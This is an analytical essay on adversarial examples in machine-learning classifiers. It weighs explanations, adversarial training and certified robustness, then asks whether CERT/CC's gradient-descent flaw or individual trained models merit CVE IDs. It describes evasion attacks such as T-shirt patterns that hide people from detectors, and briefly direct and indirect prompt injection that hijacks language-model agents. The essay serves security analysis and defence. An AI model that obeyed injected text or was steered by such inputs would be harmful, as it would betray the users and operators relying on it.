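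More complicated networks have safe distances too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. If one label scores clearly higher than the rest, a small enough change to the input can't alter which label wins. After ordinary training, though, nobody knows the exact constant, and the distance that can be proved safe may be too small to be useful.

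A change in the classifier's label is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* includes this condition for linear classifiers by requiring the input to be farther from the true decision boundary than from the classifier's.

A more defensible claim is that, for most inputs a standard network gets right, an attacker can find a change that makes the network wrong but wouldn't change a person's answer. The evidence for this is strong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network classified 94.78% of its test images correctly, but none of them when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

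### Is gradient descent the cause?

The linear example works no matter how the classifier got its weights. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace the earliest research on the problem to 2004, a decade before the well-known attacks on deep networks. That year, other researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam e-mail could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five methods on the task of recognising handwritten digits. Two of them, neural networks and logistic regression (a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability), learned by gradient descent. The others were:

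- *Support vector machines*, which place the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the categories.
- *Decision trees*, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input.
- *Nearest-neighbour classifiers*, which find the most similar training examples and copy their label.

The researchers could fool all five. They tuned most of their attacks until nearly every altered digit fooled the model it was made for, then tried the altered digits on other models. The decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the digits made to fool other kinds of model, depending on the kind. The neural network did best in this comparison, with error rates between 1% and 38%, but an attacker who targets a neural network directly can fool it much more often. The alterations were quite large, up to a quarter of the full brightness range for three of the methods, although people can still read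 digits altered that much.

The nearest-neighbour result is the strongest evidence against CERT/CC's explanation, because that method only stores the examples and involves no training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes a similar point about neural networks with random rather than trained weights.

Some settings make a support vector machine look much safer. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied a setting that controls how smoothly the score varies between training examples. The attacker uses gradient descent to alter the input step by step and lower the score. When the score was less smooth, the attack often got stuck in flat regions where no step made a difference, and the classifier lost no accuracy. But a stuck search doesn't prove that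 no adversarial input exists, and Han and Rubinstein designed a different search that worked better when there were more than two categories. CERT/CC similarly warns that defences that merely hide the gradient fail once the attacker knows about them.

Some evidence supports CERT/CC's view. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that an idealised form of gradient descent tends towards fragile two-layer networks even when robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends this result to networks that do well on new data. The theory in *Feature Averaging* (2024) suggests a mechanism. When a category contains several distinct groups of examples, gradient descent tends to make each unit of the network respond to an average of the groups, and an attacker can exploit this by shifting an input in the direction opposite to that average.

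In these cases the training method matters, since a better network existed and gradient descent did not find it. But the proofs cover only small networks and simplified data, so the problem may not arise in the same way in the large networks that products use.

Changing what gradient descent minimises can also reverse the result. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses logistic regression when the loss is calculated on each example after the worst small change to it, instead of on the original example. Gradient descent then moves the weights towards the direction that leaves the widest margin after such changes. The optimiser is the same with either loss, so it can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

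### Geometry, data and the training objective

Researchers have proposed several explanations that don't depend on gradient descent. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers, so many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Attacks based on this idea work well, but the idea doesn't fully describe what happens inside a network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the tested networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

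Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer geometric explanation. They considered all the images that a network confidently assigns to a category such as "cat", including many that look like noise to a person, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. For small images made up of 3,072 numbers, they estimated about 3,060 directions, whereas natural photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills nearly the whole space of possible images, and a picture of a dog is never far from it.

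In a simplified mathematical model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a region fell from about 500 when the region had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. Among 18 real networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that having fewer dimensions makes a network robust, because training for robustness could also reduce the number of dimensions.

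Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Photographs of cats may share faint patterns that people don't notice but that reliably predict the label. A classifier that uses these patterns will do well on ordinary tests, but an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) quotes the main study behind this idea, by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, which describes the vulnerability as "a property of the dataset" that is not necessarily caused by standard training. This would explain why an input made to fool one model often fools another, since different algorithms can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data.

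The training objective helps explain why a network would rely on such patterns. CERT/CC's formula averages the loss over inputs and their labels, and includes no penalty for a wrong answer on an altered copy of an input. Even *θ*⋆, the best possible weights by this measure, need not resist attack, so the gap between *θ*⋆ and the "good enough" *θ̂* can't be what makes the network vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a deep network can represent a function that resists adversarial inputs, but that standard training doesn't require it to learn one.

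These explanations are compatible, and I see no need to choose between them.

The data contain fragile patterns, the objective rewards a model for using them, and small changes add up across many features. On this evidence, the flaw comes from training for ordinary accuracy on complex inputs, which developers can do with many algorithms. Gradient descent makes the flaw worse in some settings, but it can also produce much more resistant models when the objective rewards resistance.

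### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training changes the objective. For each training example, the program searches for the small change that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a network's error rate under one simple attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

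Many early results were too optimistic because researchers tested their defences against weak attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes how Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and used it to re-examine more than 50 defended models. In most cases, the original figures overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks models by this test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image datasets.

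| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

This is much better than the 0% that Salvatore and colleagues measured for the standard network, but an attacker still succeeds on many images. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

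The accuracy losses in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the best ordinary models often have different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel matched the designs as closely as possible, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the benchmark. Two robust models each scored about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts.

The figures for accuracy under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. They also cover only one kind of change at a time. *Auto-ART* describes an earlier benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Robustness, measured by each model's worst result, fell below what random guessing would achieve.

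### What certified robustness adds

A *certificate* is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular input. For the linear classifier, the division above is the proof. The stated size is 0.05 if it is measured on each feature separately, or about 1.58 if it is measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

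*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies two leading approaches for deeper networks when the limit is on straight-line distance. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and greater confidence takes more computation. The other approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Brau and colleagues explain that the safe distance is then at least the winning label's lead over the runner-up, divided by the product of the constant and the square root of two. If the lead is 0.5 and the constant is 1, no change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the answer.

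Until recently, this second approach worked only with small networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled it to between one and two billion weights in *LipNeXt*, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they report an improvement of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks in the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of 1.

A radius of 1 allows only a small change. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about two-thirds of one step on the 255-step scale. The ImageNet attacks in the table can move every value by four steps. The attacker could instead make larger changes, but only to very few pixels.

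A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If a face-login product confidently mistakes a stranger for the owner, Brau and colleagues' method can certify that the product will make the same mistake when the photograph changes slightly.

These limits also don't cover many of the attacks that worry vendors. CERT/CC's examples include eyeglass frames that fool facial recognition and stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes in a 2019 closed-course test. Both are easy to see and change part of the image by far more than a few steps.

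CERT/CC's claim that an attacker can always succeed is too strong, because a certificate rules out success within its radius. Its practical warning has held up better. When CERT/CC last updated the note in June 2020, it knew of no specific practical solution and recommended adversarial training together with other layers of defence. Models have become more resistant since then, but none of these results is a general solution.

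### Is uncontrollable output a property of generative models?

MITRE's CWE-1426 assumes that nobody can directly control what a generative model produces. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *AI 100-2*, also covers generative models. Vassilev (2025) presented the 2025 edition for NIST in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*.

Vassilev divides AI risks into inherent and adversarial. Inherent risks include errors, "hallucinations" (false output worded as fact) and flaws in the surrounding software. Adversarial risks come from people who deliberately disrupt, evade, compromise or misuse a model. "Inherent" here means that things can go wrong without an attacker. Developers can still fix some of these problems, as they routinely do with software flaws.

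Attackers may want to make a generative model unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or bypass its owner's restrictions. The main methods include direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, and indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text reaches the model through a document or web page. For classifiers, NIST's taxonomy lists support vector machines and logistic regression alongside neural networks, so NIST does not confine the problem to one training method either.

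Vassilev's strongest claim is that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees, meaning ones that hold however much computing power an attacker has. He adds that researchers have proved impossibility results that make security "intractable". The claim about guarantees is too broad if it includes every classifier, because a Lipschitz certificate holds within its radius against any amount of computing power. The slides don't state the assumptions behind the impossibility results, so readers can't tell from them how widely those results apply.

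Pessimism about robustness is easier to justify for language models. A robustness certificate requires a sensible way to measure how small a change is, and text doesn't have an obvious one. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may write an entire document and doesn't have to keep it similar to a harmless original.

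The design of language models is another obstacle because they rely on *attention*, a calculation that lets each part of a text influence how the model processes the other parts. Brau and colleagues state that standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, but they exclude attention from that statement. Hu and colleagues avoided attention in their network because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Salvatore and colleagues warn that getting a model to behave well across every possible text and image may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

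The training objective has a similar limitation. A language model learns to predict text, and its makers then train it to favour acceptable replies. Both stages make good replies more likely on the training examples and on prompts like them, but neither imposes a rule that holds for every prompt. No known training method can guarantee that every reply from a general-purpose model will comply with a policy, so in this limited sense, uncontrollable output is inherent in the method.

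Developers can control other kinds of unpredictability. Lowering the temperature makes replies to the same prompt more consistent, though they may still be wrong. Vassilev warns that attackers who hijack an agent may be able to run code or take data from its environment, but the developer can restrict what the product does with the model's output, as with PandasAI.

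## Could a learning algorithm or a trained model be given a CVE ID?

CERT/CC numbered its note on gradient descent VU#425163 but did not assign it a CVE ID, although as a CNA it could have. In 2020, Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC checked the note against the assignment rules and found that the rules favoured one CVE ID for gradient descent. They then considered giving IDs to individual trained models instead.

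For the first test they used version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules*, which distinguishes between what a CNA must, should and may do. Under these rules, a flaw can meet every condition for an ID without the CNA being required to assign one.

### Is it a vulnerability?

Version 3.0 did not strictly define a vulnerability. Its glossary defined it generally as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware, but CNAs did not have to use that definition. They relied mainly on their own judgement and three rules.

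Under rule 7.1.1, if a product's owner considers an issue to be a vulnerability, everyone else must accept that. Gradient descent has no owner to make that decision. For MD5, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, could stand in for an owner because it published the specification, and CNAs treat a standards body as the vendor of what it specifies. No such body maintains gradient descent, which has many variants and whose basic stochastic form for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who first published it as the vendor, but thought this a poor fit because nobody expects them to maintain it. They did not regard the missing vendor as a serious obstacle, because analysts also identify vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

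Under Rule 7.1.2, a CNA should recognise a vulnerability if the issue violates a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that a classifier's policy could be an acceptable error rate. Suppose the maker of a face-login product accepts that one stranger in 50,000 will get into an account by chance. An attacker with a doctored photograph can produce that error on demand, so the maker's figure no longer describes the risk. Such policies are hard for security analysts to work with, partly because a single wrongful login doesn't prove that the rate is too high.

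However, the error rate in this example is the face-login product's. Gradient descent also trains models that recommend films, and it has no acceptable error rate of its own. Rule 7.1.2 therefore better supports identifying a vulnerability in the product than in the algorithm.

Rule 7.1.3 is more permissive. Under it, a CNA may recognise a reported vulnerability if it is new and has a negative impact. Spring and colleagues reason that an attack would do no harm in some systems trained by gradient descent but would surely harm security in others. That is probably true, but it makes the condition easy to meet, since most programming techniques cause harm in some product. The word "new" also fits poorly, because researchers had been publishing on the problem since 2004.

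The case for calling the flaw a vulnerability depended on the second and third rules and on the CNA's discretion. These rules allowed CERT/CC to call it one but did not require it to.

### One number or many?

Once a CNA has decided that something is a vulnerability, it has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. The CVE Program expected a separate ID for each vulnerability that could be fixed independently. Its older guide, *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that a separate fix only has to be possible, so the vendor can still repair several flaws in one update.

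This test is hard to apply when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. A technique that made networks trained by gradient descent resist adversarial inputs might or might not work for other kinds of classifier. Under version 3.0, CNAs were to assign a single ID if they were unsure whether two issues were independently fixable. Spring and colleagues think the reason is that splitting an ID later is easier than merging two.

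Other rules cover flaws that appear in several products. When products share vulnerable code, they share an ID. This doesn't help with gradient descent, because two companies can train networks by the same method without having any code in common. The rule that decided the matter was 7.2.5, for products that have a vulnerability because they use the functionality or specification of another product. It had three possible outcomes:

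- If there was a secure method of using the functionality, each known vulnerable implementation had to get its own ID.
- If there was no secure method, the CNA had to assign one ID for all of them.
- If the CNA was uncertain, it should assign separate IDs.

Floating-point arithmetic is an example of the first outcome. Computers store many fractions as approximations, so in most programming languages 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. The error is usually harmless, but it can cause a security problem in a program that depends on an exact result. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2006-6499 as a vulnerability that resulted from such errors. They also note that rules FLP00-C to FLP07-C of a secure coding standard for C explain how to handle floating-point numbers properly. A careful programmer can therefore avoid the problem. When a product handles these numbers incorrectly, the ID goes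 to that product and not to floating-point arithmetic.

MD5 is an example of the second. Its fingerprints can be forged however good the rest of the program is, so the remedy is to stop using it where forgery matters. CVE-2004-2761 identifies this vulnerability in the algorithm itself. The same approach works for protocols. Spring and colleagues say it is useful to give a protocol one ID because this makes clear that the designer or standards body is responsible for the fix.

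"On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems" groups gradient descent with MD5. No one knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, and according to VU#425163 the problem affects every system trained that way. CVE assignment rule 7.2.5 therefore required a single ID rather than one for each product.

### How close is the comparison with MD5?

Differences between MD5 and gradient descent make this result less certain than it looks. An attacker who exploits MD5 gives the files to the flawed algorithm itself, whereas the doctored photograph goes to the model that gradient descent produced, usually long after training has finished.

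Developers can remove MD5's flaw by switching to a stronger algorithm, but replacing gradient descent doesn't remove a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs, because attackers can fool decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers too. If a CVE ID named gradient descent as the flaw, developers might replace it and still have the vulnerability.

The result also depends on what it means to use an algorithm securely. Spring and colleagues asked whether anyone could *train* a model securely with gradient descent, and in 2020 the answer was no. But rule 7.2.5 was about a secure method of *using* the functionality. A private photo album and a face-login product that also requires a PIN can both use a fragile classifier without much risk. If these count as secure uses, gradient descent looks more like floating-point arithmetic, which has known errors that a careful developer can keep from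 doing damage. Each product that fails to prevent the damage gets its own ID. Spring and colleagues allow that a system might use a vulnerable algorithm without exposing all its flaws.

MD5 is a problem for this second reading because it also has safe uses, such as checking whether a file was damaged by accident, yet it has a CVE ID. This is possibly because MD5 was meant to provide security and no longer does, whereas gradient descent was only meant to reduce a loss, which it still does well.

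If a CNA finds both readings plausible, it is uncertain whether there is a secure way to use gradient descent, and rule 7.2.5 recommended separate IDs in that case. The CNA would assign a single ID only if it were confident that no secure way exists.

### Scope and the remaining requirements

Spring and colleagues had little trouble satisfying the other rules. CERT/CC's scope as a CNA covers vulnerabilities that it coordinates, including this one. The note was already public and had no CVE ID. Rule 7.4.6 allowed a CNA to assign IDs for products that it didn't own, provided that customers controlled them, and gradient descent runs in many such systems. Rule 7.4.7 advised against IDs for products that are neither publicly available nor licensable, but anyone can use gradient descent.

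Finally, rule 7.4.8 discouraged CNAs from considering factors outside the rules. Spring and colleagues describe this as a requirement, although the CVE Program worded it as a recommendation. The recommendation still had some force, because if a CNA refused an ID for an outside reason and someone took the case to the organisation above it, that organisation should assign the ID.

Spring and colleagues concluded from this that VU#425163 seemed to deserve a CVE ID. They did not recommend one, because several of CERT/CC's analysts thought the flaw was better described as a weakness.

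Their test did not reach the part of version 3.0 that sets out what a CVE record must contain. A record had to name an affected product and give the affected or fixed versions, but gradient descent has no version numbers. CERT/CC might have written "all versions" or listed some models that researchers had already fooled, but neither would have fit well. The MD5 record has a similar problem, though MD5 does have a single published specification.

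Version 3.0 is better described as allowing an ID for gradient descent, and mildly favouring one, than as requiring one. The only "must" that supported assigning an ID was in rule 7.2.5, which covered how many IDs to assign, not whether to assign any.

### The same test under the current rules

Version 4.0 replaced these rules on 8 August 2024. The latest edition, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program does not apply rule changes to existing IDs, so MD5 keeps its ID. A CNA that considered VU#425163 today would have to apply the current rules.

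| Question | Version 3.0 | Version 4.2.0 | Effect on the case for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a vulnerability? | No strict definition | A definition that begins with a weakness in a product | Weaker |
| What if the owner calls it one? | Others must accept this | CNAs should agree | None, as there is no owner |
| What if it gets past a detection technique? | No specific rule | Usually not a vulnerability | Weaker for some uses |
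| How many IDs? | One if there is no secure way to use it, otherwise one per vulnerable implementation | The same | None |
| What if there is no fix? | No specific rule | CNAs should assign an ID anyway | Stronger |
| What if the CNA can't decide? | Left to the CNA's discretion | CNAs should lean towards assigning an ID | Stronger |

The first half of the CVE Program's current definition of a vulnerability requires an exploitable weakness in a product, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half is CERT/CC's definition, nearly word for word. The CVE Program does not explain in its rules whether a vulnerability must satisfy both halves or only one. If one is enough, the flaw in gradient descent qualifies under the second. If both are required, the CNA must also show that gradient descent is a product.

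In version 3.0, the CVE Program called "product" a broad term that includes standards, protocols and application programming interfaces, which let one program call on another. Learning algorithms were not on the list, but the list was not exhaustive.

Rule 4.1.13 in version 4.2.0 provides a better argument. It says CNAs may treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as new vulnerabilities. One of its examples is CVE-2004-2761, the MD5 flaw, which the CVE Program attributes to advances in computing power, so the precedent that Spring and colleagues relied on is now part of the rules. The rule covers gradient descent reasonably well, because the spread of classifiers into cars and login screens was a change of this kind. It also answers the objection that the problem is too old to count as new.

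The counting rule, now 4.2.14, has hardly changed. The CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation "if there is a secure way of using the ...". Otherwise, it "MUST assign a single CVE ID". If the CNA is unsure, it should assign different IDs, as before. Research since 2020 hasn't settled which case applies, because developers still can't train a network that resists every realistic attack. The CNA would still assign one ID under the narrow reading of "secure way" and many under the broader one.

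The main new difficulty is rule 4.1.6, which the CVE Program revised for version 4.2.0. Under it, CNAs should not treat getting past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The rule is probably meant for products like antivirus software, which is known to miss some viruses, so one miss doesn't make it vulnerable. The same argument applies to a classifier that looks for malicious files or spam, whether or not its makers trained it by gradient descent. The argument is less convincing for face login, which is more than an extra layer of detection because it controls access to an account.

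One exception to the rule is for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A CNA might apply this exception to a standard network because attackers can fool the network so easily, but it may work well when nobody is attacking it, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is ineffective. Another exception is for a specific vulnerability in one implementation of the technique, which favours giving an ID to the implementation rather than the method.

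Other changes make assignment easier. CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a fix is not a reason to deny gradient descent an ID. They also may not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the CVE Program gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. Three members of the program's board discussed this "technology neutral" approach on the podcast We Speak CVE when version 4.0 came out.

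CNAs are also under more pressure to assign IDs. A CNA should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is public and within its scope. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should still assign one, so that people can identify and discuss what the CVE Program calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue. CERT/CC would probably still have the necessary scope, because CNAs that coordinate reports can cover any product that a more specific CNA doesn't, and gradient descent has no supplier that would take precedence.

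The record itself would be a little easier to write. It must still identify at least one affected product, but a CNA can now use details other than versions to do this. A product can also have the status "unknown" while people investigate it.

The number of IDs therefore doesn't change. A CNA that regards gradient descent as a vulnerable product with no secure use must still give it one ID. But the CNA must first decide that it is a vulnerable product, and that decision is now harder to justify for the algorithm than for something with a name and a security purpose, such as a face-login product. A CNA that remains undecided has more reason than before to assign an ID.

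### A number for a trained model

The second option is to give CVE IDs to model objects but not to gradient descent. Each model object has a version, and people may download and use the same one for years. Spring and colleagues consider a model object fairly clearly a product. This may have happened already, since a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving its models has a CVE ID.

Spring and colleagues use the example of a pattern, designed by a group led by Xu, that was printed on a T-shirt and stopped two object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. An *object detector* is a model that finds and labels the things in a picture. The two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, were both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues call the hypothetical ID for this flaw "CVE-tee".

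Even in this example, Xu's group had not released its code or stated exactly which model files it had tested, so Spring and colleagues had to rely on details in the paper. They judged that at least two public files were vulnerable: the version of Faster R-CNN in torchvision, a software library, and the version of YOLOv2 that comes with a program called darknet. A CNA would be wise to test those exact files before naming them in a record.

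CVE-tee meets several requirements that gradient descent has trouble meeting. The models have names, identifiable distributors and versions, anyone can download them, and a tester can repeat the attack. It is harder to find a security policy that the attack violates, because a general-purpose detector comes with no promise that it will catch people who are trying to hide. Missing a person makes the count slightly wrong when the detector is used to count visitors in a shop, but lets a burglar walk past when it is built into an intruder alarm. Under the current rules, CNAs should not recognise a vulnerability where there is no security impact, so the alarm is a much stronger candidate for a CVE ID than the model file.

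The T-shirt attack seems to fall outside rule 4.1.4, under which CNAs should generally not treat physical attacks as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's examples of physical attacks involve theft, damage and access to hardware, while the person in the T-shirt only has to walk past the camera. Even if the rule did apply, there is an exception for products with a security feature or claim that covers the attack, and an intruder alarm would probably qualify.

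Some models have no public file because they run only on their makers' servers. Under version 3.0 of the CVE Program's rules, CERT/CC could not assign an ID to a flaw in such a service because CERT/CC did not own the service and customers did not control it. The program has since dropped this restriction, and CNAs now mark these records with a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

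YOLOv2 is also a framework for training new detectors, so a CNA could give the CVE ID to the framework instead of the algorithm or a model object. If the fault came from the training data, the CNA could give the ID to the data. Spring and colleagues leave both possibilities for later work.

### How many IDs would there be?

Spring and colleagues would give each distinct learning algorithm its own CVE ID, even when the type of flaw is the same. Versions of one algorithm would share an ID unless someone could fix them independently. This would add few IDs compared with the roughly 20,000 that the CVE program assigned in 2019.

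The 2020 paper gives two estimates of how many CVE IDs would be assigned to model objects, and they are hard to reconcile. One is several orders of magnitude more than for algorithms, because one algorithm can produce a great many models. The other, in the conclusion, is no more than several hundred a year. If "several orders of magnitude" means at least a thousandfold, both estimates can be right only if algorithms receive less than one new ID a year. Several hundred more IDs would have increased the 2019 total by only a few per cent, but far more trained models are in public circulation now than when the paper was written.

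The thought experiment uses a single ID, CVE-tee, but the counting rules could require more than one. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 have different designs and weights, and someone could retrain one without changing the other, so the flaws are independently fixable. A CNA should assign two IDs unless the two files shared vulnerable code.

New attacks on a model that already has a CVE ID are harder to classify. Suppose torchvision's maintainers retrain Faster R-CNN until the published pattern no longer works, and a researcher then designs another pattern that does. Under rule 4.2.8, the CNA can treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep using the old ID. Assigning a new ID for each pattern could continue indefinitely, while under the old ID the vulnerability may never count as fixed. An ID for the algorithm avoids this choice because it covers every pattern from the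 start, but it gives users no way to record which attacks their model now resists.

### What happens to copies and descendants?

People often copy, convert and retrain published models. Faster R-CNN's developers first released it for MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and later for Python. Other developers then made versions for the machine learning libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras. Spring and colleagues think some of these versions might be similar enough to share a CVE ID, but warn that tracking every version derived from a model would be a lot of work.

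The current rules would help with only some of them. Products that share vulnerable code share an ID, and although the rule mentions only code, it presumably also covers exact copies of the weights. A model trained from scratch on the same photographs has its own weights, so it should get a separate ID if the T-shirt works on it too.

Fine-tuned models are the difficult cases. To fine-tune a model, a developer trains existing weights further on new examples, perhaps to recognise the company's own uniforms. The new model inherits much from the old one, but the extra training may have changed its response to the T-shirt, and nobody will know until they test it. A CNA that can't tell whether the two models share vulnerable code should assign different IDs. Each fine-tuned model that fails the test could then end up with its own ID, and users would learn little about the others from the original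 model's record.

An algorithm ID would cover all these descendants as long as their makers used gradient descent. But a product's owner would have to know how the model inside it was trained, and vendors of proprietary products rarely publish this. Spring and colleagues note that organisations often leave models out of their asset lists, but expect models to be easier to identify than algorithms. An administrator can at least look for a model's file.

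### How specific could the advice be?

An ID for gradient descent could support only general advice. According to Spring and colleagues, an operator could keep hostile patterns out of the sensor's surroundings, change the sensor so that such patterns are harder to make, filter data before it reaches the model, monitor the running system for attacks, or limit what the rest of the software does after a wrong answer. These measures are sensible, but the owner of a particular camera couldn't tell from the list which one to use.

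The advice for CVE-tee can mention clothing. A site could require uniforms and have guards enforce the rule without machine learning. It could also switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images. An attacker would then need a garment that gives off a misleading pattern of heat, which is harder to make than a printed T-shirt.

However, these suggestions depend on more than knowing which model is affected. They are specific because the record would describe one attack and because Spring and colleagues have a guarded site in mind. Uniforms, for example, wouldn't help a car that has to detect pedestrians. The distributor of a general-purpose detector doesn't know whether its users run warehouses or build cars, so it would have to write separate advice for each. The maker of a finished product knows the setting and can give better advice than either kind of ID would allow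 on its own.

### Would every released model carry an open ID?

Spring and colleagues warn that, when they wrote, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If CNAs gave IDs to model objects, every machine-learning system could be released with at least one open ID, meaning an ID for a vulnerability that nobody has fixed.

They don't see this as necessarily bad, because the IDs would warn people to think carefully before letting a model make decisions that affect security. But a warning that applies to every model doesn't help anyone choose between them. A buyer comparing two detectors would find open IDs on both, even if one was much harder to fool.

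The objection applies at least as strongly to algorithm IDs. Spring and colleagues expect systems that use a vulnerable algorithm to inherit its ID. Every product with a network trained by gradient descent would then carry the same unresolved ID, including products that no attacker can reach. A trained model, by contrast, would get an ID only after someone had found a flaw in it, because a CNA needs reasonable evidence of a vulnerability before it assigns one. Researchers test popular models more often, so those models would get most of the IDs, and an obscure model with none might look safer than it is.

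The CVE Program already wants CNAs to assign IDs for products that no longer receive fixes, and has a tag for such records, so permanently open IDs would not be new. Users can respond to those records by replacing the old product with a supported one. The owner of a detector that misses the T-shirt could also switch to another model, but would have to test it against the same pattern and probably others.

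## Why do some analysts call these flaws weaknesses, and does the argument hold?

Spring and colleagues discussed the note on gradient descent with CERT/CC's analysts. They report that "several of us" thought the flaw might fit better in a list of categories, such as CWE or OWASP's list of mistakes to avoid. They also attribute this view to "many analysts" and to "at least some" professionals. They give no count, so we can tell only that the view had real support in the group that had published the flaw as a vulnerability.

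The CVE Program's rules favoured assigning an ID, but the analysts' intuitions went against it. Spring and colleagues couldn't tell which should change, so they made no final recommendation.

Set out step by step, the case for "weakness" looks like this:

1. Adversarial inputs can fool every system trained by gradient descent.
2. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for repairing it.
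3. The only known remedy is *defence in depth*, which means surrounding the model with several other safeguards.
4. Attackers have more control over the inputs of some products than of others, so a product may use gradient descent without being open to attack.
5. A CVE ID for the flaw would therefore give nobody a specific thing to repair.
6. The flaw is a weakness, and it belongs in CWE.

The points about ownership, remedies and exposure come from the discussion at CERT/CC. The claim that every such system has the flaw comes from the note itself. The step about repair draws more on the chip and software company NVIDIA, which has published a similar argument about trained models. CERT/CC's analysts had a related worry that an ID would oblige people to make a repair that doesn't exist.

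### When a number creates a duty to repair

Many organisations require their staff or suppliers to fix known vulnerabilities promptly. In US federal agencies, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry needs a CVE ID. Under this reading, agencies have no duty to patch a flaw without an ID. Spring and colleagues trace the reading to NIST, which sets the security standards for civilian agencies and also runs the database.

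*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a November 2021 Stanford working paper by Dempsey and Grotto, notes that people often read supplier contracts the same way, taking a requirement to patch all known vulnerabilities to mean everything in that database.

Suppose an agency uses neural networks to filter e-mail, sort scanned forms and watch a car park, and its contracts give suppliers 30 days to patch every known vulnerability. If CERT/CC gave gradient descent a vulnerability ID, all three suppliers would be in breach after 30 days because they would have no patch to install. Security teams count retiring a system as a fix, so the agency could comply by switching off all three systems, including the form sorter, which may never receive a hostile input.

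The severity score would add to the pressure. Organisations often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, to help decide what to repair first. The base score reflects a reasonable worst case, which for a learning algorithm could be a car crash. Spring and colleagues scored the flaw in gradient descent at 10.0, even when they assumed that an attack would reveal no confidential data. They doubted the result and suspected that CVSS was the problem, but an organisation that sets repair deadlines by score would still put gradient descent first.

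This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns how organisations react to IDs and doesn't affect what kind of flaw this is. Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's rules discouraged CNAs from weighing outside considerations, which surely include a customer's repair policy. The agency could also solve the problem itself by accepting mitigations where no patch exists.

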